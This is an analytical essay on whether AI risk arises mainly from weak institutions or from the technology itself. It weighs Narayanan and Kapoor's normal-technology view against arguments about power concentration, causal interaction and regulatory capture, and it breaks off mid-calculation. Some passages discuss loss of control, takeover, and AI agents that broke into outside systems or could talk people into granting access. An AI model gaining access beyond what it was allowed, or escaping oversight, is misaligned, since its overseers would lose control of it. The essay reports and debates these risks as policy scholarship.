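# Is AI Risk Mainly a Failure of Existing Institutions or a New Problem Created by the Technology?

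## The two views and what would count for each

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems, or the people who own and use them, cause serious harm. Researchers disagree about both how likely such harm is and where it comes from. Some trace it to institutions: companies that answer to very few people, and legislatures, courts and regulators that cannot or will not restrain them. Others trace it to the technology, which may give those who have it abilities that no earlier machine gave anyone. People who blame institutions usually recommend stronger regulators and competition law, while those who blame the technology usually recommend controls on AI in particular.

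An AI model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, code or images, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a computer terminal. It takes actions itself, while a chatbot that answers a question leaves a person to act on the answer.

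On the institutional view, AI risk is mainly a failure of existing institutions to restrain those who build and use technology. Concentrated private power and weak oversight both predate AI. Oversight is weak when legislatures, courts, regulators and the public are poorly able to see what powerful actors do and to stop or punish it. A contributor to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *We need not focus so much on AI technology* writes that any technology will produce "the outcomes that the system incentivizes". The best-known holders of this view are the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they place AI alongside electricity and the internet and reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology fixes its own social effects. They expect AI's downsides, including inequality,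 to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, and cite *Power and Progress* (2023) by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Their version of the view is mild, and in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan judged preparations for catastrophic risk to be unfinished but "on track".

On the technology view, advanced AI creates a distinctive risk because it changes what the people who control it can do and whom they need. Rulers and owners have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the loss of that leverage "human redundancy". The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours argues in its profile *Extreme power concentration* that present checks and balances suit a world that runs on human labour and in which capabilities are fairly even. People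 who hold the technology view fear outcomes such as coups that need no human soldiers and a slow loss of ordinary people's economic weight. Another branch of the view concerns the AI systems themselves. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) asks whether our assumptions about authority would survive a radical gap in capability between governors and governed, and finds structural failures on four of six dimensions. No system with that kind of advantage exists, so the finding is conceptual, not empirical.

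Neither side denies the other's starting point. 80,000 Hours opens by noting that almost six billion people now live in countries without free and fair elections, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have profound effects. The dispute is also about more than speed, though people often argue as if it were only about that. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their position, because harm arises when someone deploys a system, and institutions can act at many points during deployment. A reply, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that a technology can arrive gradually and still break with its predecessors. The journalist Derek Thompson describes both camps in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). One points to railroads, Standard Oil and AT&T, monopolies that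 governments eventually had to deal with; the other answers that no car ever improved its own design. Both camps can accept rising scores on capability tests, so those scores will not settle the dispute.

### What "risk" covers

The word "risk" here covers four kinds of harm. Misuse means that someone intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm or commit crime, as ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the term. In an accident, a system fails in a way nobody wanted, for instance by giving wrong medical advice. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot readily stop or correct the systems. Concentration of power means that a few people, firms or states hold a growing share of economic, political or military control. Stead and Hobbs call such concentration extreme only if AI enables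 a small group to gain power, the group uses that power to disempower most people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Official lists group the risks a little differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has chapters on malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and puts loss of control under malfunctions. The headings under systemic risks are labour markets and human autonomy, and concentration of power has no heading of its own.

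The two suspected causes probably do not weigh equally in all four cases. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy, while organisational and competitive failures may depend more on incentives and on decisions to deploy. There is a long institutional literature on accidents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which holds that failures in complex, tightly coupled systems often begin with organisational decisions rather than an isolated technical fault. But agents' greater autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does damage, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. So a conclusion about accidents may not apply to loss of control, and a conclusion about misuse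 may not apply to concentration of power.

### Three readings of "mainly"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "mainly". On one reading, the main cause is the factor whose change would remove more harm. This requires comparing how much harm would remain if institutions became strong and AI stayed as it is with how much would remain if institutions stayed as they are and advanced AI did not exist. The epidemiologist Etsuji Suzuki, in *Unraveling Causality* (2025), describes this as the "what if?" question and distinguishes it from "why does it happen?"

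"Mainly" can also refer to why harm occurs in some countries, firms and years but not in others. On this reading, the main cause is the one that varies with the harm, even if the other cause makes a larger difference. If every country has access to the same frontier models, differences in harm between countries cannot come from the models, however dangerous the models are.

"Mainly" can also be a practical word, about where the next unit of effort should go. That depends on what the effort would achieve and how many people are already working on the problem. 80,000 Hours rates problems by scale, neglectedness and solvability, and much of its case for prioritizing AI's role in concentrating power rests on neglectedness. Many people in governments, law, universities and civil society work on concentrated power in general, but 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen who work on AI's role in it.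 A reader could believe that old institutional failures do most of the damage and still accept that priority.

The best remedy for a harm can be entirely different in kind from its cause. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives the example of phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that can cause intellectual disability, which a change of diet can prevent. Likewise, a danger that comes from AI may have an institutional remedy, so it seems confusing for either side to treat a good remedy as proof of what caused the danger.

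### Why shares of blame may not add up

Epidemiologists have good reasons to distrust answers that divide causation into shares, such as "60% institutions, 40% technology". The basic model comes from Rothman's *Causes* (1976). In the wording quoted by *Educational note*, a guide to types of causes, a cause "initiates or permits, alone or in conjunction with other causes" the events that lead to an effect. A sufficient cause is a full set of conditions that inevitably produces the effect, and a component cause is one member of that set. In Rothman and Greenland's example, flipping a switch turns on a light only if the power supply, wiring and bulb are in order. People call the switch the cause because flipping it is usually the last step, but removing any component leaves the room dark.

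Rothman and Greenland use invented figures for head and neck cancer to show how the shares of cases attributed to different causes can sum to more than 100%. Per 100,000 person-years, the rate is 1 case among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke, and 12 among those who do both. If the people who do both had not smoked, their rate would be 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of their 12 cases, or 75%. If they had not drunk, their rate would be 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. The shares sum to 142% because some cases require both smoking and alcohol, and each calculation counts those cases in full. Rothman and Greenland add that such sums have no upper limit.

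The same arithmetic applies to institutions and AI. The figures below are invented too, and they measure risk on an arbitrary scale.

| | Ordinary technology | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong institutions | 1 | 5 |
| Weak institutions | 3 | 30 |

Risk is 30 points in a world with weak institutions and advanced AI, and 1 point in a world with neither. Repairing the institutions lowers the risk from 30 to 5, which removes 25 of the 29 added points, or 86%. Removing advanced AI lowers it from 30 to 3, which removes 27 points, or 93%. Weak institutions alone add 2 points and advanced AI alone adds 4, so the other 23 points exist only when both are present. Either change removes those 23 points, which is why the two shares sum to about 179%. This is called interaction, meaning that two causes together produce more harm than the sum of what each produces alone.

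In symbols, let W be 1 if institutions are weak and A be 1 if advanced AI exists, and let each be 0 otherwise. Then

risk = 1 + 2W + 4A + 23WA.

The effect of weak institutions is 2 + 23A, which is 2 points with ordinary technology (A = 0) and 25 with advanced AI (A = 1). How much institutions matter therefore depends on which technology they face.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin met the same difficulty with genes and environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), he imagined two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick doesn't measure either man's contribution. Researchers often try to avoid this problem by using the analysis of variance, the standard method for estimating how much of the variation in an outcome each cause explains.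 Lewontin objected that this gives only a local answer, because the share assigned to environment depends on which genes are common in the population, and vice versa. The shares hold more generally only if the effects simply add, and he saw little reason to assume that they do. The sociologist Jeremy Freese, in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation* (2006), judged that several of Lewontin's observations were correct and still under-appreciated three decades later.

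Rothman and Greenland use an example about chickens to show how this misleads careful observers. Some strains of chicken develop yellow shanks if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to many strains sees the trait in only one and concludes that it is genetic. A farmer who owns only the susceptible strain, and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, concludes that diet causes it. Studies of technology can go wrong in the same way. Scholars who compare countries with access to the same AI models will tend to find that institutions explain the differences, because the models do not vary, while scholars who follow one country as a new technology arrives will tend to find that the technology explains the changes.

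Lewontin thought the nature-nurture debate arose because people treated two causes that work jointly as if they competed. People could make the same mistake with institutions and technology, and surveys of AI risk already show that the two overlap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, describes governance failure as a risk in its own right and, in one passage, as a direct cause of other harms such as unsafe deployment.

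The question is still meaningful. Lewontin's alternative was to study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. The four cells above form a small table of this kind, and the two views imply different numbers for them. Suppose strong institutions with advanced AI gave a risk of 28 instead of 5. Repairing institutions would then remove only 2 of the 29 points, and removing AI would remove 27. The shares would sum to exactly 100%, and the technology view would be right in its purest form. If weak institutions with ordinary technology already gave 28, and strong institutions with advanced AI only 3, the institutional view would be right in its purest form.

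### Technologies that require a political order

Whether strong institutions could hold the risk from advanced AI at 5, or would leave it near 28, depends partly on what kind of technology AI is. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner distinguished the claim that a technology requires certain social and political conditions, as a practical necessity, from the weaker claim that it is strongly compatible with them. His clearest case of a requirement is the atom bomb, which needs a centralised and rigid chain of command under any regime that owns one. His example of compatibility is solar power. Its advocates said that it suited a democratic society because communities could build and run it locally, but they did not claim that it required democracy.

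Winner also separated conditions inside a technical system from conditions in the society around it. The bomb needs an authoritarian chain of command, but a country with bombs can remain a democracy if it works to keep authoritarian habits from spreading beyond that chain of command. Similarly, even if frontier models turn out to need secrecy and tight control inside the company that trains them, the rest of society may not need the same.

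In these terms, the most extreme technology view is that advanced AI requires concentrated power. Leading supporters of the technology view mostly don't go that far. 80,000 Hours says that concentration is not inevitable, and that continued competition or cheaper routes to capable models could leave power spread out. This is a claim about compatibility, and a supporter of the institutional view could accept most of it. The two sides still disagree about whether institutions strong enough to contain the risk can survive once the people at the top no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

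### Two tests

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their guide that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. The four-cell table suggests two tests of the two views that do not depend on which one a person starts with.

One way to test the two views is to compare the same technology under different laws, regulators or owners, or before and after a reform. A sharp fall in harm where institutions are stronger would support the institutional view, while little change would support the technology view. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) proposes a similar test, which is to see whether audits, incident reporting and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) reliably reduce harm. It also proposes tracking whether simple trends keep predicting AI performance, but that concerns only the technology and cannot help decide between the two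 views.

The other test is to hold the institutions fixed and vary the technology. Researchers can follow one country or agency as a new technology arrives, or compare how the same agency copes with two different technologies. A jump in harm supports the technology view, while harm that stays at its old level supports the institutional view.

In practice, it is hard to hold either institutions or technology fixed. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* describes how AI could disrupt institutions, for example by concentrating authority in the companies that provide models. If oversight weakens after AI arrives, this may look like an institutional failure even though the technology helped cause it. Institutions also shape technology. Winner described how research at American land-grant universities, including work on a mechanical tomato harvester, tended over decades to favour large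 agribusiness, so what looked like an effect of the machine was partly the result of an earlier institutional choice.

A more serious limit is that historical evidence comes mostly from the ordinary-technology column. In the invented example, a perfect study of that column would find that weak institutions raise risk from 1 to 3, but it could not show that risk reaches 30 when weak institutions are combined with advanced AI. Even a researcher who also knew that advanced AI raises risk to 5 under strong institutions would predict only 7 by adding the two effects, or 15 by multiplying them.

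## The argument that institutions are the main problem

Narayanan and Kapoor have stated the institutional view more fully than anyone else, but they present it as a worldview and not as a formal argument. Put as premises and a conclusion, the case runs roughly like this:

1. AI does good or harm when someone puts it to use, so events inside the laboratory settle little by themselves.
2. Who uses AI, for what purpose and within what limits depends on incentives, laws and the existing distribution of power.
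3. Those incentives and laws were already failing to restrain powerful firms and governments before advanced AI arrived.
4. Advanced AI does not put restraint out of reach. Institutions in good working order could contain it about as well as they have contained other powerful technologies.
5. Therefore AI risk is mainly a failure of institutions.

Most people who hold the technology view could accept the first three premises, which show only that weak institutions make AI more dangerous. The dispute is over the fourth premise, which in the four-cell table means that strong institutions would keep the risk from advanced AI near 5 points rather than near 28.

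### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their case for the fourth premise by distinguishing what a system can do from how much power it has, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* point out that a model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. Power also requires money, legal authority, access to other systems and the cooperation of other people, and institutions decide who gets those. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, quotes and disputes the passage that defines power in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

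In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that many limits on AI systems are, and should be, outside the systems themselves, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. For example, a trading program that becomes twice as good at trading still can't spend money from an account it has no access to.

The distinction between capability and power holds only if an AI can't use its capabilities to gain access, for example by breaking into an account or talking somebody into opening it. The two sides disagree about whether it can. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting political events. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why AI should stop at the human level, and notes that the best human forecasting has improved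 several times since the 1980s. The guide also says that controlling AI systems without first giving them the right goals does not seem particularly hard, though Narayanan and Kapoor revised their position in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems.

### Slow adoption

The fourth premise also depends on institutions having enough time. In the original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and adopting those products. The legal scholar Paul Ohm illustrates these stages in his June 2026 Jotwell review of their work. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms widely adopt the tool. Each stage has its own obstacles, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects to take decades.

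Narayanan and Kapoor take some of their evidence from medicine, where the health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Errors like this make careful organisations slow to adopt AI. They also cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. That figure is now old, but Narayanan gave a newer example in a 2026 interview with the writer Yascha Mounk: AI already writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He argues that writing code was only about a third of the job. The rest is deciding what to build, then checking it, delivering it and taking responsibility for it, and that work has expanded to fill the time AI saves.

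This evidence is about the economy and doesn't apply to misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor say so in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. A criminal attacking a hospital's computers doesn't have to persuade a committee or retrain staff. For misuse, then, their argument depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more (the offence-defence balance) and on how well society prepares.

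### Why takeover ranks below inequality

Narayanan and Kapoor rank entrenched discrimination, inequality, concentration of power and the erosion of democratic institutions above AI takeover as risks. One reason is that these harms have precedents and takeover does not. In its summary of the original essay, the Austin ML Journal Club (2025) remarks that they were already persistent problems with older machine-learning systems and that AI can make them worse.

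Narayanan and Kapoor also call takeover a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could find out whether it is. The asteroid YR4 was a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but the true chance was either 0% or 100%, and better measurements could show which. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast speculative risks with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes from how events will unfold.

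The AI Futures Project replies that the two are not so clearly distinct. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and another quarter were above 40%, so nobody has an objective probability for nuclear war either. The project also points out that in March 2020 some commentators discounted a coronavirus pandemic because predicting one required several unproven assumptions. This reply seems right as far as it goes, because being unsure whether a risk is zero is no reason to treat it as zero.

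There is a better argument for Narayanan's ranking than calling some risks "speculative". He argues in his *AI as Normal Technology* slides that many proposed defences against superintelligence require more concentrated corporate and government power. If he is right, guarding against takeover worsens the risks he ranks highest, and policymakers have to choose which to reduce. Someone who thought the defences could work without concentrating power would have much less reason to rank the risks at all.

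### Resilience and the failure to build it

This argument leads to a policy of resilience, which means building society's ability to withstand and recover from misuse or accidents without controlling the technology at its source. Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Writing a fraudulent email is much the same task for a program as writing an honest one, so it is better to defend against the email after it is written, with spam filters, browser warnings and staff training.

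The main alternative is nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous models out of most people's hands. The May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls it brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no equivalent. The main techniques are public, and models that anyone can download are months behind the best closed ones. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, nonproliferation fails all at once, and a society that relied on it has no other defences ready.

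Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is computer security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and for a while fifteen-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. Companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and getting better at repairing software, and governments did not restrict computers. Automated tools have been better than unaided people at finding flaws for years. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained more because they had deeper access to their own systems. For biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

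The computer-security case is good evidence that open access to a dangerous tool can end well, but weaker evidence that it will do so again, because the defenders were mostly software companies with money and expertise. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies remain poorly defended and that the transition won't be smooth by default.

The essay argues that government has not already invested in resilience because ordinary policymaking in the United States has become slow and rigid. Decades of added veto points and procedural requirements have reduced state capacity, the government's ability to carry out its decisions. Resilience needs new laws, money, cooperation between agencies and help for thousands of local bodies, while a restriction on a few AI companies needs only an order from the president. Even on transparency and auditing,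 where both camps largely agree, Narayanan and Kapoor found no concrete federal action by May 2026.

This diagnosis supports the third premise but makes the recommended remedy look harder to carry out. If the American government can't do ordinary policymaking, a plan that requires a lot of it may fail too. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the difficulty but still prefer to fix policymaking, because that would also help with every later technology. A reader who expects dangerous capabilities within two or three years may agree with them about the cause and still find this remedy too slow.

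### How regulators fail

Besides failing to act because of sclerosis, a government may act in ways that serve the wrong people. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because each firm has more at stake than each consumer. If a rule costs each of a hundred million consumers one dollar and gives ten firms ten million dollars each, consumers have little reason to study it, while the firms have a strong reason to lobby for it. Stigler listed what firms want from the state, including subsidies, fixed prices and barriers to new competitors. He tested his theory partly on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s, which railways wanted low and farmers who used trucks wanted high.

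This account of regulatory capture is easy to apply too widely, because almost any disappointing rule benefits some firm. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone alleging capture should give a defensible account of the public interest, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this change and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence makes regulation worse but still worth having.

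By this standard, a weak AI law is not by itself evidence of capture, because legislators may have lacked staff or honestly believed that a stricter law would do more harm than good. Heavy lobbying isn't enough either, unless it changed policy. The distinction between capture and incapacity also affects the remedy. An incapable agency needs people and money, while a captured one needs protection from the industry, and giving it more authority could make things worse.

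Even an honest and capable regulator faces a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses, habits and infrastructure depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer options that they could correct later, since he did not think better prediction would solve the problem.

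Collingridge's dilemma partly supports the institutional view because it shows that late and clumsy control of technology is an old pattern that doesn't depend on any special property of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on its first half, that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, when they compare making AI policy now to planning for electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The second half, that a technology is hard to control once it is widespread, fits their view less well. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, whereas a government can lift a restriction on release. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that can be reversed, which would support holding some models back. The counterargument is that governments often keep powers they were supposed to give up, so the restriction may be less reversible than it looks.

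### Who chooses what AI becomes

Ohm, who is broadly sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor, complains in Jotwell that they say too much about resilience and too little about how AI will reinforce the power of people who already have too much of it. They do trust markets more than many of their allies would. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their opinion that market forces will often give developers and deployers enough incentive to prevent accidents, with safety regulation filling the gaps. More radical proponents of the institutional view assume the opposite, that the firms' incentives are the problem.

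In *Power and Progress*, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make an economic case for this view, arguing that a technology can develop in several directions and that people with money and influence choose among them. Ordinary workers gain when the chosen direction makes their labour more valuable and they have enough bargaining power to claim a share. Neither happens automatically. In the first decades of British industrialisation, output grew while most workers' real wages rose little and their hours got longer. Wages improved later, as new industries created new tasks and unions and wider voting rights gave workers some bargaining power. Acemoglu and Johnson think that today's technology firms put too much effort into automation and surveillance and too little into tools that make workers more productive.

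If they are right, some of the apparent effects of AI come from an earlier choice about what kind of AI to build. The argument is strong for wages and surveillance. It is weaker for misuse, because a model built with the best intentions to help biologists may also help someone make a pathogen, whoever chose the direction of development.

In *The Tech Coup* (2024), Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, argues that governments have handed firms work the state used to do, in areas such as cybersecurity, communications infrastructure and intelligence gathering. Each contract may make sense alone, but over time officials lose the expertise to do the work or even to judge it, while commercial secrecy keeps legislators and journalists from seeing how firms use their position. Governments then have to ask these companies for advice on how to oversee them.

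The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, makes a recent version of this argument in *Artificial Power* (2025). It holds that a few firms which already controlled cloud computing, data and access to customers have used AI to extend that control. It also holds that talk of an imminent superintelligence and of a race with China helps these firms win public money and fend off regulation. The firms may benefit from these fears, but that doesn't show whether the fears are unfounded.

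Schaake and AI Now both make a stronger case about how firms gained power than about what AI adds to it. Much of what Schaake describes would be a problem even if language models had never worked. That is what the institutional view claims, but it also means that her evidence comes largely from the ordinary-technology column of the table and can't establish the fourth premise.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that a large model is a way for people to use information that others have accumulated, rather than an intelligent agent. They compare it to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy. A market compresses what millions of buyers and sellers know into prices, and a bureaucracy compresses messy lives into categories that an official can act on. Both lose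 information, and both made large societies possible while also doing serious damage. A language model similarly summarizes a vast body of human text.

Comparing large models to earlier information systems, such as bureaucracy, gives the institutional view more history to draw on, because societies responded to those powerful systems with new rules and new professions, such as editors. But the comparison also blurs the distinction between the institutional view and the view that the technology creates a new problem. If a large model is a successor to bureaucracy, it is partly an institution itself, and its arrival changes existing institutions as well as testing them. The comparison is also a better fit for chatbots that answer questions than for AI agents that act over many steps.

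### Thompson's objection: abilities that nobody planned

Derek Thompson accepts much of the economic case but disagrees about danger, because of emergent abilities, which appear in a model without its developers having designed or foreseen them. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's May 2026 reply to him, he argues that such abilities set AI apart even from other general-purpose technologies, since developers do not know what risks they are creating. A carmaker, by contrast, knows before the first sale that its car cannot design a virus. Thompson concludes that AI may justify extraordinary rules, including rules that keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

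One reply, from Narayanan and Kapoor in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, is that the social effects of powerful technologies, from cars to social media, have always been hard to predict because they arise from how people and technology interact. With AI, hardly anyone foresaw how common AI companions would become, while the widely predicted surge in AI election manipulation had not happened when they wrote in September 2025. They conclude that policymakers should prepare to respond to many kinds of harm rather than count on predicting the right one.

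This answers a slightly different objection from Thompson's. He worries about surprises in what the model can do, while the guide's examples are surprises in what society does with it. The history of flaw-finding tools doesn't fully answer his objection either, because each tool did one job in a field that already had professional defenders, whereas a general model might acquire a dangerous ability in a field without them.

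But unforeseen abilities are a problem for Thompson's remedy too. A government can't restrict dangerous models until it knows which ones are dangerous, and if the developers don't know, officials probably won't. On either view, the most helpful measure is testing before release, which gives defenders time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor accept voluntary testing of this kind and consider it a mild intervention. The remaining dispute is whether a government should be able to block a release when a model does badly in the tests.

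### The objection from speed

Other critics say that institutions may be perfectly sound and still too slow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts this in terms of a gap between capability and control. Let C be the capability of AI systems to do consequential things and K the capacity of institutions to control them, both on the same scale. The gap is C − K, and it widens whenever C grows faster than K. Suppose both start at 10, C doubles every year and K grows by half. After two years C is 40 and K is 22.5. The institutions have more than doubled their capacity and have fallen 17.5 points behind. (These figures are invented, and nobody has a common scale for the two quantities.)

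There is some evidence that K grows slowly. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) claims that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. It describes how governments founded AI safety institutes around the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and how Britain and the United States renamed theirs within two years. Narayanan himself told Mounk that policymakers took well over a decade to respond to social media and will have to get faster.

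He does not accept that C is rising as fast as test scores suggest. If harm requires deployment, the relevant capability is what people have put to use, which grows only as fast as organisations adopt it. The AI Futures Project replies that the speed of adoption depends on the most aggressive adopters rather than on careful institutions such as hospitals and courts. It adds that AI also spreads without institutional approval, citing a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. It is most concerned about AI companies, governments and armed forces, a small group that could change the balance of power even if average adoption stayed low.

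Average adoption is the right measure for job losses, where Narayanan has the stronger argument, but not for misuse and concentration of power, which a few users are enough to cause. The speed objection therefore weakens the fourth premise where the institutional view most needs it. Institutions may still be able to cope, because they can also slow C down, for instance by limiting what AI agents may do without a person's approval. But the more institutions rely on such restrictions on AI, the closer the two sides' policies become.

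### A new failure or an old one

Critics can argue that if a competent regulator fails to cope with AI, this shows that AI poses a new problem, and calling the failure "institutional" only describes where the damage appeared. For comparison, a bridge built for loads of 10 tonnes may collapse under 8 tonnes because nobody maintained it, or under 40 because nobody expected such a load. We could call both a failure of the bridge, but it was defective beforehand only in the first case.

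The best reply is that legislatures and regulators, unlike bridges, are supposed to adapt to new conditions, so an inability to adapt is a defect that existed before AI revealed it. There is also evidence of this defect outside AI. According to the guide, American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though everyone can see the harm the delay causes.

Without some limit, though, this reply would make the institutional view true by definition, because any harm from any technology could count as a failure to adapt to it. To keep the claim testable, its supporters need to name institutions that adapt well and predict that these will contain AI. If agencies with a good record on other technologies fail with AI as badly as agencies that adapt poorly, the main problem is the demands AI places on institutions.

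The reply also doesn't cover institutions that worked until AI damaged them. One route that *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* lists is a change in how much effort it takes to participate in public decisions. An agency that invites comments on a draft rule can read several thousand letters, and before AI nobody would have called that limit a failure. If AI makes letters almost effortless to write, the agency may receive several million and be unable to tell which ones express a citizen's opinion.

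### Emergency powers

Institutionalists also resist treating AI as exceptional because the exceptional powers used to control it could themselves become dangerous. In the May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor treat extraordinary intervention as a matter of degree. A measure is more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens companies for what criminals might do with their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders. They regard export controls on chips as modest by this standard. Requiring licences for every capable model, or banning the release of models for download, would be close to the extreme.

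Proponents of this argument expect mild controls on AI to become severe. Capable models spread within months, so a government serious about nonproliferation has to keep widening its controls, first over downloads, then over paid access and perhaps over the movement of researchers. The next powerful digital technology would lead to the same demands for control. Proponents also see the US government's designation of the AI company Anthropic as a supply chain risk as a sign that officials will use such control. Licensing raises a further worry under Stigler's theory of regulation, because a licence is a barrier to entry that the largest AI companies could afford more easily than their challengers.

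Ordinary institutions have a mixed record of resisting expansions of government power. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also restricted encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some, but court rulings and executive decisions later undid the restrictions. However, terrorist attacks with dynamite helped expand federal surveillance, and much of that expansion lasted.

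The worry is a good reason to prefer narrow powers that expire and that courts can review. It doesn't justify doing nothing, because inaction could lead to the same outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into extraordinary measures. Officials who write emergency rules in the week after a disaster will probably take more power, with less scrutiny, than a legislature would have granted them beforehand.

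## The argument that advanced AI changes who holds power

An official who takes emergency powers still needs police, clerks and soldiers to use them, and the technology view starts from this dependence. As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. Rulers and owners have always needed many people to carry out their decisions, and those people could refuse.
2. The possibility of refusal has restrained rulers and owners, even where laws were weak.
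3. Advanced AI could do the work of most of those people, and its developers could train it to obey.
4. Laws and elections would restrain the powerful less well after that, because it takes people to enforce them.
5. Therefore advanced AI creates a danger that institutions with a good record on earlier technologies may not contain.

Supporters of the institutional view can accept the first two premises. They dispute whether AI will replace the people who matter, and whether the law would stop working if it did.

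### How many people a ruler needs

Selectorate theory is an attempt to work out how much it matters how many supporters a leader needs. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) describe every political system by two numbers, S and W. The selectorate (size S) is the set of people with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (size W) is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, S was large because every adult could vote, but W was tiny because he needed only the Republican Guard and his own clan. The same four political scientists developed the theory at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003).

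The number of supporters a leader needs, W, affects what she spends money on. Suppose she has $1,000, which would buy a public good, such as a clean water supply, worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs 10 supporters, she can give each of them $100 instead, and they will prefer the cash. If she needs 100, the money comes to only $10 each, and they would rather have the water. The two options are worth the same to each supporter when she needs 50, so whatever her character, she does best by bribing her supporters if she needs fewer than that and by governing well if she needs more.

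The ratio W/S affects loyalty. A supporter who helps a challenger into office can't be sure of a place in the new coalition, because the new leader can pick W people out of S. The supporter's chance of a place is about W/S. A simplified calculation shows why a small ratio makes loyalty cheap. Suppose he receives g dollars a year and values each year's money at 90% of the previous year's. Staying loyal is then worth 10g in total. If he defects, he gets a single payment c from the challenger, followed by a W/S chance of receiving g in every later year, which is worth 9g × W/S. The challenger therefore has to offer at least

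c = 10g − 9g(W/S).

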